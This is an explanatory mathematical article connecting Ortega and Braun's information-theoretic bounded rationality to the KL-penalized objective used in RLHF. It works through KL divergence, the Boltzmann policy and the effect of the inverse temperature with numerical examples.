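# Information-theoretic bounded rationality and the inverse temperature of KL-regularized policies

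## Background: policies, divergence, bounded rationality and RLHF

Information-theoretic bounded rationality is a theory of how agents decide when they cannot examine all their options. Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and colleagues developed it in a series of papers from about 2011, using mathematics from statistical physics and information theory. An agent in the theory has a default way of behaving. It can depart from the default to gain utility, but every departure incurs a penalty measured in information. One number, the inverse temperature, sets the exchange rate between utility and information. At an inverse temperature of zero the agent stays at its default, and as the inverse temperature grows without limit the agent becomes a pure utility maximizer.

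Developers widely use an objective of the same form to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward a model for responses that people would prefer and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty's coefficient is one divided by the inverse temperature. This shared algebra does not by itself show that the trained model is a bounded-rational agent, or that a smaller penalty is a step towards pure maximization.

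### Choosing among too many options

The textbook account of rational choice is expected-utility theory. An agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities under that action.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) examines the computation that last step requires. If there are $N$ options and no structure to exploit, the agent has to evaluate every option to find the best one, which is feasible when $N$ is small. The paper's example is a search for the longest straw. One measurement can show that a straw is longer than 20 centimetres, but showing that it is the longest requires measuring all the others. One can do that with a few straws, but with an enormous heap one can hardly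 do better than draw straws at random until one is long enough.

In some of OpenAI's early experiments with GPT-2, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes, the model continued a passage by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly one sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations, too many to score them all, whatever the scoring rule.

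Bounded rationality is decision-making under limited resources, such as time, memory, energy and computation. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, made it a subject of its own in the 1950s. He proposed that agents under such limits satisfice rather than optimize, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough.

Later theorists formalized the idea in several incompatible ways. Epsilon-optimality keeps the old standard but accepts any decision within some margin of the best. In meta-reasoning, the agent subtracts a penalty for evaluating each option from that option's utility and maximizes the difference, which is awkward because working out the difference also takes resources. Under bounded optimality, the ideal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. The heuristics school of Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten gives up on general principles of optimality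 and studies collections of simple rules. The information-theoretic approach, which includes Ortega and Braun's theory, penalizes the agent according to how far deliberation moves its choice probabilities from their starting values.

### Policies, priors and KL divergence

A policy is a probability distribution over actions. It can describe an agent that acts differently in identical circumstances, as well as one that always takes the same action, in which case that action has probability 1. A language model is a policy whose actions $x$ are full responses to a prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

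The prior policy, $Q$, is the distribution the agent starts from. In Ortega and Braun's theory, it represents what the agent knows about good choices before deliberating. In RLHF, it is the reference model, usually the model just before reinforcement learning. $P$ is the policy after deliberation or reinforcement learning.

Both literatures measure the gap between $P$ and $Q$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

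$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The ratio inside the logarithm, called the density ratio, is how many times as likely an option is under the new policy as under the prior. KL divergence is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over options drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Take a model with two possible replies to a question, one short and one long, and let it start out giving each half the time. After some training it gives the short reply 90% of the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

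$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

Had the model not moved, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence. It can never be negative.

With the two policies swapped, the sum is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.511 nats. The answer changes because the average now uses the old probabilities, so the long reply, where the two policies differ most in ratio, has a weight of one half instead of one tenth. If training removes the long reply, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, because the long reply has probability 0.5 under $Q$ and zero under $P$. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though engineers often call it one.

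RLHF and the information-cost theory both use $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, with the new policy as the first argument, which machine-learning writers call the reverse KL. Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model put little. The penalty is smaller when the new model stops giving responses that the reference model often gave. A policy that drops half of its prior's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of 0.693 nats, as in the two-reply case, but a policy that gives all its weight to a response with a prior probability of one in a million has a divergence of $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. The other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, penalizes the new model for failing to cover what the reference model does often.

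Summing over $10^{113}$ continuations is infeasible, so developers sample responses from the model in training and average the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF begins with a language model pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. The later stages train it to do what a user asks, which is a different task. The standard example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

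1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them (about 13,000 training prompts).
2. The contractors ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer (about 33,000 prompts).
3. The researchers let the model from step 1 write responses to some 31,000 further prompts, scored them with the reward model, and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to make high-scoring responses more likely.

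RLHF greatly changed the model's behaviour with a modest amount of human labour. Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Step 2 has to turn comparisons into a number. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes as

$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

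If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, people would be expected to prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88% of the time. Training picks the reward function that makes people's actual choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

The learned reward is an estimate of noisy human judgements. When Ziegler, Stiennon and their co-authors chose the best of four summaries or the best of four passages for sentiment, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick check of accuracy. We therefore distinguish the proxy reward $U$, which the training optimizes, from the true utility $V$, which is what the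 designers want and which $U$ may measure badly.

The KL penalty enters in step 3. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues, the score for a response is the reward minus a charge:

$$R(x)=U(x)-\beta\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If the model in training is ten times more likely than the reference model to give a response, the penalty on that response is $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. If it is less likely than the reference model to give the response, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The average penalty over the model's own responses is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$.

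They used the KL penalty for practical reasons. It encourages varied output and keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style experiments, labelers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. None of these reasons involves limited time or computation. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty towards a reference model.

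### The shared objective

In the theory of bounded rationality, the quantity that the agent maximizes is the free energy. Set next to the RLHF objective for a single prompt, in the same letters, it looks like this:

$$\text{Free energy:}\quad F[P]=\sum_x P(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

$$\text{RLHF:}\quad J[P]=\sum_x P(x)U(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

With $\alpha=1/\beta$ they are the same function of $P$. From here on, $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Many authors instead use $\beta$ for the inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty in their notation. Gottwald and Braun (2020) do so in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, as does at least one paper on language models, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025).

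In the two-reply model, let the short reply have utility 1 and the long one 0. Moving from an even split to 90% short raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9, with a KL divergence of 0.368 nats from the even split. At $\alpha=1$, expected utility minus the divergence penalty rises from 0.5 to $0.9-0.368=0.532$, so the move is an improvement. At $\alpha=0.5$, which is $\beta=2$, the penalty doubles and the same move lowers the total to 0.164.

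Both literatures also arrive at the same best policy, the Boltzmann policy:

$$P^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$$

where the partition function $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example at $\alpha=1$ it gives the short reply 73% of the time, for a free energy of 0.62. Ortega and colleagues derive this formula for their bounded-rational agent and Lambert for a language model, with $1/\beta$ in the exponent.

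Actual training only approximates the best policy, which no developer finds by listing responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer for this objective, with many components. The formula also applies to rewards that don't come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is something checkable, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLVR has the same KL-regularized form and differs only in the source of the reward.

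Gottwald and Braun explain that this free energy, which expresses a trade-off between utility and information, differs from the one in Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of the brain. Friston's free energy measures the mismatch between a trial distribution and a reference function.

### What is in dispute

Whether the KL penalty makes a trained language model bounded-rational depends on how the penalty is interpreted. The algebra allows at least three interpretations and does not determine which is true of a given system. In Ortega and Braun's theory, the information cost represents a limit on the agent, which would choose better if it could deliberate more. In RLHF, the developers choose $\beta$, and their choice partly reflects distrust of the reward far from familiar text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) treats the reference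 model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so that training becomes an approximate Bayesian update and involves no scarce resource.

In theory, lowering $\beta$ is the same as maximizing reward more strongly in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. In practice, $\beta$ is nonzero, it multiplies a penalty relative to one particular reference model, and the algorithm optimizes the objective only approximately.

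These questions matter because many arguments that powerful AI would be dangerous assume strong maximization of a flawed goal. In these arguments, designers specify a goal that omits something they care about, and the system damages what was omitted by maximizing the goal. The argument applies much less well to a system that stays near ordinary behaviour and improves on it a little. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of safety strategies for language models, gives as a reason to use KL penalties that designers usually do not want a model to maximize the reward without bound. If the inverse temperature of a trained model measures how hard it maximizes, then developers can adjust this hazard and determine its level from their own training configuration. If it does not, they could wrongly judge a model safe because $\beta$ is large or dangerous because $\beta$ is small.

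## Deriving the free-energy objective from the cost of search

Developers of language models subtract a KL penalty from the reward because it helps in practice. Ortega and colleagues try to derive the same expression by modeling deliberation as a random search for a good enough option, which takes more effort when fewer options qualify.

### Why reasoning about the cost of reasoning fails

In meta-reasoning, the agent maximizes $U-C$, its utility minus the cost of evaluating an option. Ortega and colleagues object that $U-C$ is just another utility function, so maximizing it again requires a perfect maximizer and is typically harder than the original problem. This maximization also has its own costs, which the agent has left out. If the agent includes them, it faces a third problem with further costs, and so on without end. For example, a chess player short of time who first works out how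 long to spend on each line has already used some of that time. People and programs can and do budget their thinking. The objection is only to using meta-reasoning as the definition of bounded rationality.

Ortega and colleagues instead propose an agent that does not know its own limits. It tries to maximize $U$, producing a series of provisional answers. Its resources run out at a moment it cannot foresee, and it has to act on the answer it has. They formalize this as a one-player game of incomplete information in which nature secretly picks a penalty function from a collection, and the agent learns which one only when its deliberation stops. To an outside observer, the agent appears to deliberately maximize $U-C$, although it never calculated $C$.

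This stops the regress but does not specify the form of $C$. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimizes. They need a model of the deliberation to get a penalty with a definite form.

### The cost of a search

In the model, the agent draws at random from a reference set $B$, which contains everything it would consider, until a draw lands in a target set $A$ inside $B$. Each draw succeeds with probability $\Pr(A|B)$, so the expected number of draws is $1/\Pr(A|B)$. For example, if one straw in a hundred is long enough, the agent will draw 100 straws on average.

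The decision complexity $C(A|B)$ is the cost of narrowing $B$ down to $A$. Ortega and colleagues impose three requirements on it.

- The cost depends only on the conditional probability $\Pr(A|B)$, through some continuous function $f$. It makes no difference what the options are or how the agent examines them.
- Costs add up over stages. Narrowing a large set to a medium one and then the medium one to a small one costs as much in total as going from large to small directly.
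- A less probable target costs more.

If the first stage keeps a fraction $p$ of the large set and the second keeps a fraction $q$ of what remains, the direct route keeps $pq$. The first two requirements therefore give

$$f(pq)=f(p)+f(q).$$

Suppose that halving a set costs one unit. Narrowing it to a quarter then costs two units, and narrowing it to an eighth costs three. One can also reach one half in two equal stages, each keeping about 71% of the set, so each of those stages costs half a unit. Repeating the argument gives $f$ at every rational power of one half, and continuity fills the gaps. The only functions that fit all three requirements are

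$$f(p)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln p,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad C(A|B)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(A|B)},$$

with $\alpha$ any positive number.

The cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, not to the number itself. Narrowing a set to a tenth, and then to a tenth of that, costs $2.3/\alpha$ at each stage, or $4.6/\alpha$ in total. The expected number of draws is 10 for each stage and 100 for the direct search. A cost proportional to the number of draws would violate the second requirement, because 10 plus 10 is not 100.

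### From search cost to utility minus KL

So far the agent has only found some element of a target set. To turn this into a choice between options, Ortega and colleagues sort the elements of the reference set into kinds, one for each option $x$. The share of each kind in the reference set $B$ is the prior policy $Q(x)$, and its share in the target set $A$ is the new policy $P(x)$.

Suppose that the two-reply model has 100 equally likely drafts, 50 short and 50 long, and that 45 of the short ones and 5 of the long ones are good enough. The prior is then split evenly between short and long. An agent that draws until it gets a good draft ends up with a short one 90% of the time, because 45 of the 50 good drafts are short.

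Write $a(x)$ for the fraction of drafts of kind $x$ that are good enough, here 0.9 for short and 0.1 for long. Bayes' rule says that

$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,a(x)}{\Pr(A|B)}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $\alpha$ and averaging over $P$ gives the identity on which the theory rests:

$$C(A|B)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{a(x)}+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

In the example with $\alpha=1$, the total search cost is $\ln 2=0.693$, because half of all drafts are good enough. If the agent knew in advance that the draft would be short, the cost would be only $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$, and if it knew that the draft would be long, the cost would be $\ln 10=2.303$. Their average, weighted 90 to 10, is 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. Ortega and colleagues interpret it as the part of the search cost that comes from not knowing in advance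 which option will come out.

One more step leads to the free energy. They define the utility of an option as its negative complexity, up to a constant:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln a(x)+\text{constant}.$$

Reversing the signs in the identity turns the cost of the search into expected utility minus $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/\alpha$. With the utilities fixed, this expression is concave in the policy and reaches its maximum at the policy the search produces.

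### Discovery or stipulation

The derivation depends mostly on its definition of utility. It starts from a fact about conditional probabilities that holds for any nested sets, and the definition turns this fact into a description of an agent that trades off its preferences against information.

The definition also leaves $\alpha$ with very little to do. Since $\alpha U(x)$ equals $\ln a(x)$ plus a constant for every choice of $\alpha$, the parameter at this point only sets the unit of cost, much like the base of a logarithm. It begins to describe how rational an agent is when the utilities come from elsewhere, say from a table of payoffs or a reward model, and the theorist is no longer free to rescale them. In the example, the 90% preference for short replies fits $\alpha=1$ with a utility gap of 2.2 between the replies, and it fits $\alpha=2.2$ with a gap of 1 equally well. Ortega and Braun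 (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give the general rule. To change the inverse temperature from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$ while keeping the prior and the final policy, replace the utilities by

$$U'(x)=U(x)-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{\alpha'}\right)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Measuring an agent's inverse temperature therefore requires knowing its utility function, including the scale, as well as how it acts before and after deliberation.

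The earliest version of the theory made this identification explicit. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, assumed that an agent does one thing more often than another because it finds it more desirable. They required utilities to be real numbers, to rise with probability, and to add up, so that the utility of coffee with a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee, up to a constant. The logarithm follows by much the same argument as above. The idea is respectable, since economists have long inferred preferences from choices, but it implies that anything an agent does more often with deliberation, including its systematic mistakes, is something it wants.

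Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give another version, based on physics, in which the axioms apply to the cost of changing a state of information. Their model case is a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction $p$ of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to $\ln(1/p)$. They treat setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions in the same way, with a different conversion factor for each. The logarithm follows from physics for the molecule but is an analogy for the train, because turning round a train that faces the wrong way takes the same work whatever probability anyone had given to its direction.

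All of these versions derive the logarithm from additivity, which is an optional assumption. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) starts from a weaker one. It defines an elementary computation as moving some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one, and a cost function as any function that increases with every such move. The definition extends to arbitrary priors by measuring likelihood relative to the prior. A family of divergences satisfies it. Up to a constant factor, KL divergence is the only member that is exactly additive when the agent splits a decision into stages, first choosing a group of options and then an option within the group. Under the others, one large decision costs at least as much as its stages combined.

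Suppose an agent must choose one of eight equally likely options. It can halve the set three times or choose directly. If the cost is KL divergence in bits, each halving costs 1, and both methods cost 3 in total. If the cost is instead the squared difference between the density ratio and 1, averaged over the prior, each halving still costs 1, but the direct choice costs 7. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL divergence may therefore represent the minimum processing cost, which no strategy can reduce further. This is a better reason for choosing KL than the axiom alone. KL would then be a lower bound on an agent's cost, and the actual cost might be much higher.

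Ortega and colleagues' central assumption is that a single number, the inverse temperature $\alpha$, can represent all the factors limiting an agent's deliberation. In the theory, an agent with a huge memory and one second to think differs from an agent with a tiny memory and a year to think only in the value of $\alpha$. Ortega and colleagues don't offer a way to calculate $\alpha$ from time and memory, and they write that the exact relationship between their information constraints and the standard measures of computational complexity, such as time and space, is not known.

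The logarithm therefore follows if additivity is accepted. Defining utility as negative complexity and using $\alpha$ alone to represent every limit are modeling choices that only a good fit to real decision-makers would justify.

### The same policy from an information budget

A second route to the free energy avoids redefining utility. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, take the utilities as given and suppose that the agent can afford to move only so far from its prior. It solves

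$$\max_P\ \sum_x P(x)U(x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le K,$$

where $K$ is a budget in nats. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on the constraint that turns a limit into a charge. With $1/\alpha$ as the price of a nat, and a second multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, the function to maximize is

$$\sum_x P(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-K\right)-\lambda\left(\sum_x P(x)-1\right).$$

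Apart from constants, this is the free energy. (Grau-Moya and colleagues call $\alpha$ itself the multiplier; strictly, it is the reciprocal.) Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(x)$ to zero gives

$$U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}+1\right)-\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\alpha U(x)-(1+\alpha\lambda).$$

The last bracket is the same for every option. Taking exponentials and choosing that constant so that the probabilities sum to one yields the Boltzmann policy, $P^*(x)=Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}/Z$. To check that this is a maximum, and the only one, substitute it back into the free energy. For any policy $P$,

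$$F[P]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

The divergence on the right is zero for $P^*$ and positive for every other policy. So the maximum free energy is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln Z$, and any other policy falls short of it by its divergence from $P^*$, divided by $\alpha$.

An information budget and a matching inverse temperature select the same policy in any one problem, but they behave differently across problems. Let the short reply have utility 1 and the long reply utility 0, with an even prior. A budget of 0.368 nats then allows the 90–10 split, which corresponds to $\alpha=2.2$. If the stakes rise tenfold, so that the short reply has utility 10, an agent with the fixed budget still gives the short reply 90% of the time, and its inverse temperature falls to 0.22. An agent with $\alpha$ fixed at 2.2 gives the short reply practically always and uses almost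 the full $\ln 2=0.693$ nats. A hard limit on capacity looks more like the fixed budget, while a fixed $\alpha$ describes an agent that can always deliberate more when more is at stake.

The budget derivation is shorter than the search derivation and does not need its odd notion of utility, but it does not explain why the limit should apply to KL divergence rather than some other quantity. It is also hard to reconcile with the case against meta-reasoning, since an agent that solved this constrained problem would be doing more work than a plain maximizer. The two are consistent only if the budget is an observer's description of the agent's resulting behavior.

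### Sequences of moves, and moves made by chance

Most decisions come in sequences. The logarithm helps here, because the log-ratio for a whole sequence is the sum of the log-ratios for its steps, and the penalty splits up in the same way. Ortega and Braun's optimality equations give each point in a decision tree its own inverse temperature. Let $s$ be the history so far, $R(x|s)$ the immediate reward for the next move $x$, and $sx$ the history after that move. The value of being at $s$ is

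$$F(s)=\frac{1}{\alpha(s)}\ln\sum_x Q(x|s)\,e^{\alpha(s)\left[R(x|s)+F(sx)\right]}.$$

One starts at the end of the tree and works backwards. Each point is the single-step problem again, where a move's utility is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. When a language model writes a single response, each token is a move, and one inverse temperature is enough.

The formula also covers settings where another player or chance determines some of the moves. As $\alpha(s)$ approaches zero, it gives the average over $Q$. A very large positive $\alpha(s)$ gives the value of the best continuation, and a very large negative one gives the value of the worst. A backgammon player would use a positive number for its own moves, zero for the dice and a negative number for the opponent's moves.

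It is a mistake to use the agent's own positive value everywhere. In the two-reply model with utilities of 1 and 0, the best free energy at $\alpha=1$ is 0.62, which is more than the 0.5 of an even split because the agent can shift its choice towards the better reply. Now let a fair coin decide, paying 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The bet is worth 0.5. With $\alpha=1$ at the coin toss the formula again gives

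$$\ln\left(\tfrac12 e^{1}+\tfrac12 e^{0}\right)=0.62,$$

and the agent will turn down a certain 0.6 for a bet worth 0.5. It behaves as if heads came up 73% of the time. The formula treats the coin's probabilities as something that the agent can move at a price, as it can move its own, but no amount of deliberation moves a coin.

The error grows with the stakes. If heads pays 10, the bet is worth 5 and the agent values it at 9.31. A one-in-a-million chance of 20 is worth 0.00002, and the agent values it at 6.19. With an inverse temperature of $-1$, the agent undervalues bets instead, and values the original coin toss at 0.38.

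A non-zero value can still make sense when the agent doubts its model of the environment. Grau-Moya and colleagues use two inverse temperatures, one for the agent's actions and one for its beliefs about how the environment responds to them. When the second is zero, the agent trusts its model. A positive value shifts its beliefs towards favourable possibilities, which can encourage exploration, and a negative value shifts them towards unfavourable ones, which makes the agent cautious where it knows little. The agent still takes a plain average over random outcomes once their probabilities are known.

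Ortega and colleagues apply the same device to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle. One box holds a known mixture of black and white balls, another holds an unknown mixture, and a person wins money if a ball drawn from the chosen box is black. Most people choose the known box, and most of them still choose it when the winning colour changes to white, although no single set of beliefs about the unknown box makes that box the worse bet both times. A negative inverse temperature on the unknown mixture produces this pattern. Suppose that the known box is half black, that all 101 possible mixtures of 100 balls in the unknown box are equally likely, and that winning has utility 1. At an inverse temperature of $-1$, the unknown box is worth about 0.46 for either colour, compared with 0.5 for the known box.

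In sequential decisions, too, one can change the utilities and inverse temperatures together without changing the agent's behaviour. Ortega and colleagues show that one can even redescribe a cautious agent facing a hostile environment as one that picks a harmful action in the hope that the environment will save it.

### Precursors

Both the formula and the idea of a cost for controlling one's choices were already known. Probabilistic choice rules of the Boltzmann form have a long history in psychology and econometrics. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that an agent that simply maximizes utility can produce such a rule if its utilities contain a particular kind of random noise. A Boltzmann pattern in someone's choices therefore doesn't prove that there is an information cost. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used noisy choice to build an equilibrium theory for games, called quantal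 response equilibrium. In 2002, Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull modelled the effort of controlling one's choice probabilities. In economics, Christopher Sims developed rational inattention, in which people have a limited capacity for taking in information, and Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay later applied it to choices among discrete options.

The most closely related method from control engineering is Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable control, from 2006. The controller changes a system's transition probabilities directly and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the passive dynamics, the way the system would move if left alone. In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues recover this method from their own axioms. With a single inverse temperature throughout, the exponential of $\alpha$ times the value obeys a linear equation, so one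 can solve the whole planning problem with matrix algebra. Todorov attributes the randomness to the environment's own dynamics, whereas Ortega and Braun attribute it to the agent's limited capacity to process information.

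## What happens to the policy as the inverse temperature rises

The Boltzmann policy multiplies each option's prior probability by $e^{\alpha U(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. It starts out giving the poor response 90% of the time, the decent one 9% and the excellent one 1%. At $\alpha=1$ the three products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum, $Z=1.219$, gives 74%, 20% and 6%. The same calculation at other values of $\alpha$ gives this table.

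| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Poor (reward 0) | Decent (reward 1) | Excellent (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.46 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00002% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 2.00 | 4.60 |

To see why the numbers move as they do, compare two options at a time:

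$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\ln\frac{Q(a)}{Q(b)}+\alpha\,[U(a)-U(b)].$$

The log-odds between two options change linearly as $\alpha$ rises, with a slope equal to the difference in their rewards, and don't depend on any other option. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, treats this as a generalized form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a classic axiom of choice theory.

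The excellent response starts out 90 times less likely than the poor one. Each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies its odds relative to the poor response by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the two are equally likely at $\alpha=2.25$. The decent response doesn't become as likely as the poor one until $\alpha=2.30$, when the excellent one is already more likely than both. The most likely response therefore changes directly from the poor one to the excellent one.

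As $\alpha$ rises, an option's probability grows while its reward is above the policy's average reward and shrinks once the average exceeds it. The decent response's probability therefore rises to a peak of 32% at $\alpha=2.25$ and then falls.

Raising the inverse temperature can make behaviour more random before it makes it less random. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, rises from 0.36 nats at $\alpha=0$ to 0.72 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.93 at $\alpha=3$, then falls to 0.004 at $\alpha=10$. The prior is concentrated on one response, so the policy has to spread out before it can concentrate on another.

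### How fast reward and divergence rise

The general laws follow from the partition function. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, collects the main facts about its logarithm. The first is that the slope of $\ln Z$ is the expected reward:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln Z=\frac{\sum_x Q(x)\,U(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{Z}=\sum_x P(x)U(x)=\mathrm{E}[U].$$

Differentiating once more, with the quotient rule, gives

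$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathrm{E}[U]=\mathrm{E}[U^2]-\mathrm{E}[U]^2=\mathrm{Var}[U].$$

So the expected reward rises with the inverse temperature at a rate equal to the variance of reward under the current policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same pair of identities for language-model training.

For the divergence, note that $\ln(P(x)/Q(x))$ equals $\alpha U(x)-\ln Z$ for the Boltzmann policy. Averaging over the policy gives $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\alpha\,\mathrm{E}[U]-\ln Z$, and differentiating that gives

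$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathrm{E}[U]+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}[U]-\mathrm{E}[U]=\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}[U].$$

A variance cannot be negative, so neither quantity falls as $\alpha$ rises from zero. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.12 at $\alpha=0$ and 0.34 at $\alpha=1$. It peaks at 0.68 at $\alpha=2.25$, then falls to 0.52 at $\alpha=3$ and 0.0004 at $\alpha=10$. Expected reward therefore follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, is steepest at $\alpha=2.25$, and is almost flat once the excellent response has nearly all the probability.

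Dividing one law by the other shows that the marginal increase in KL divergence from the prior is $\alpha$ nats per unit of expected reward, so the same gain requires more divergence as $\alpha$ rises. In the example, the increase averages 0.6 nats per unit of reward gained between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, 2.1 between 1 and 3, and 4.0 between 3 and 10.

Expected reward never falls as $\alpha$ rises under any convex penalty, not just KL divergence. Pitis gives a short argument that also covers decisions with many steps. If we compare the best policies at two inverse temperatures, each does at least as well as the other on its own objective. Adding these two inequalities shows that the policy with the higher $\alpha$ has at least as large a penalty term. Since it still does at least as well on its own objective, its expected reward must be at least as high. A rising reward curve is therefore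 no evidence that a system follows the Boltzmann formula. The result also concerns only the proxy reward, since the true utility does not appear in the argument.

### The limits and the certainty equivalent

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the policy becomes the prior. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the prior restricted to the options with the highest reward. Ortega and colleagues give the second limit as a uniform distribution over the tied best options, but that holds only when the prior gives them equal weight. If the decent response in the example also earned 2, the policy in the limit would give the decent response 90% of the time and the excellent one 10%, because those are their prior proportions. An option with a prior probability of zero stays at zero for every $\alpha$.

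The divergence levels off at $\ln(1/Q_{\text{best}})$, where $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the total prior probability of the best options. In the example this limit is $\ln 100=4.61$ nats, and the divergence has almost reached it at $\alpha=10$. Lowering $\beta$ further changes practically nothing.

For negative $\alpha$, the Boltzmann policy minimizes the free energy instead of maximizing it. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, this policy becomes the prior restricted to the worst options.

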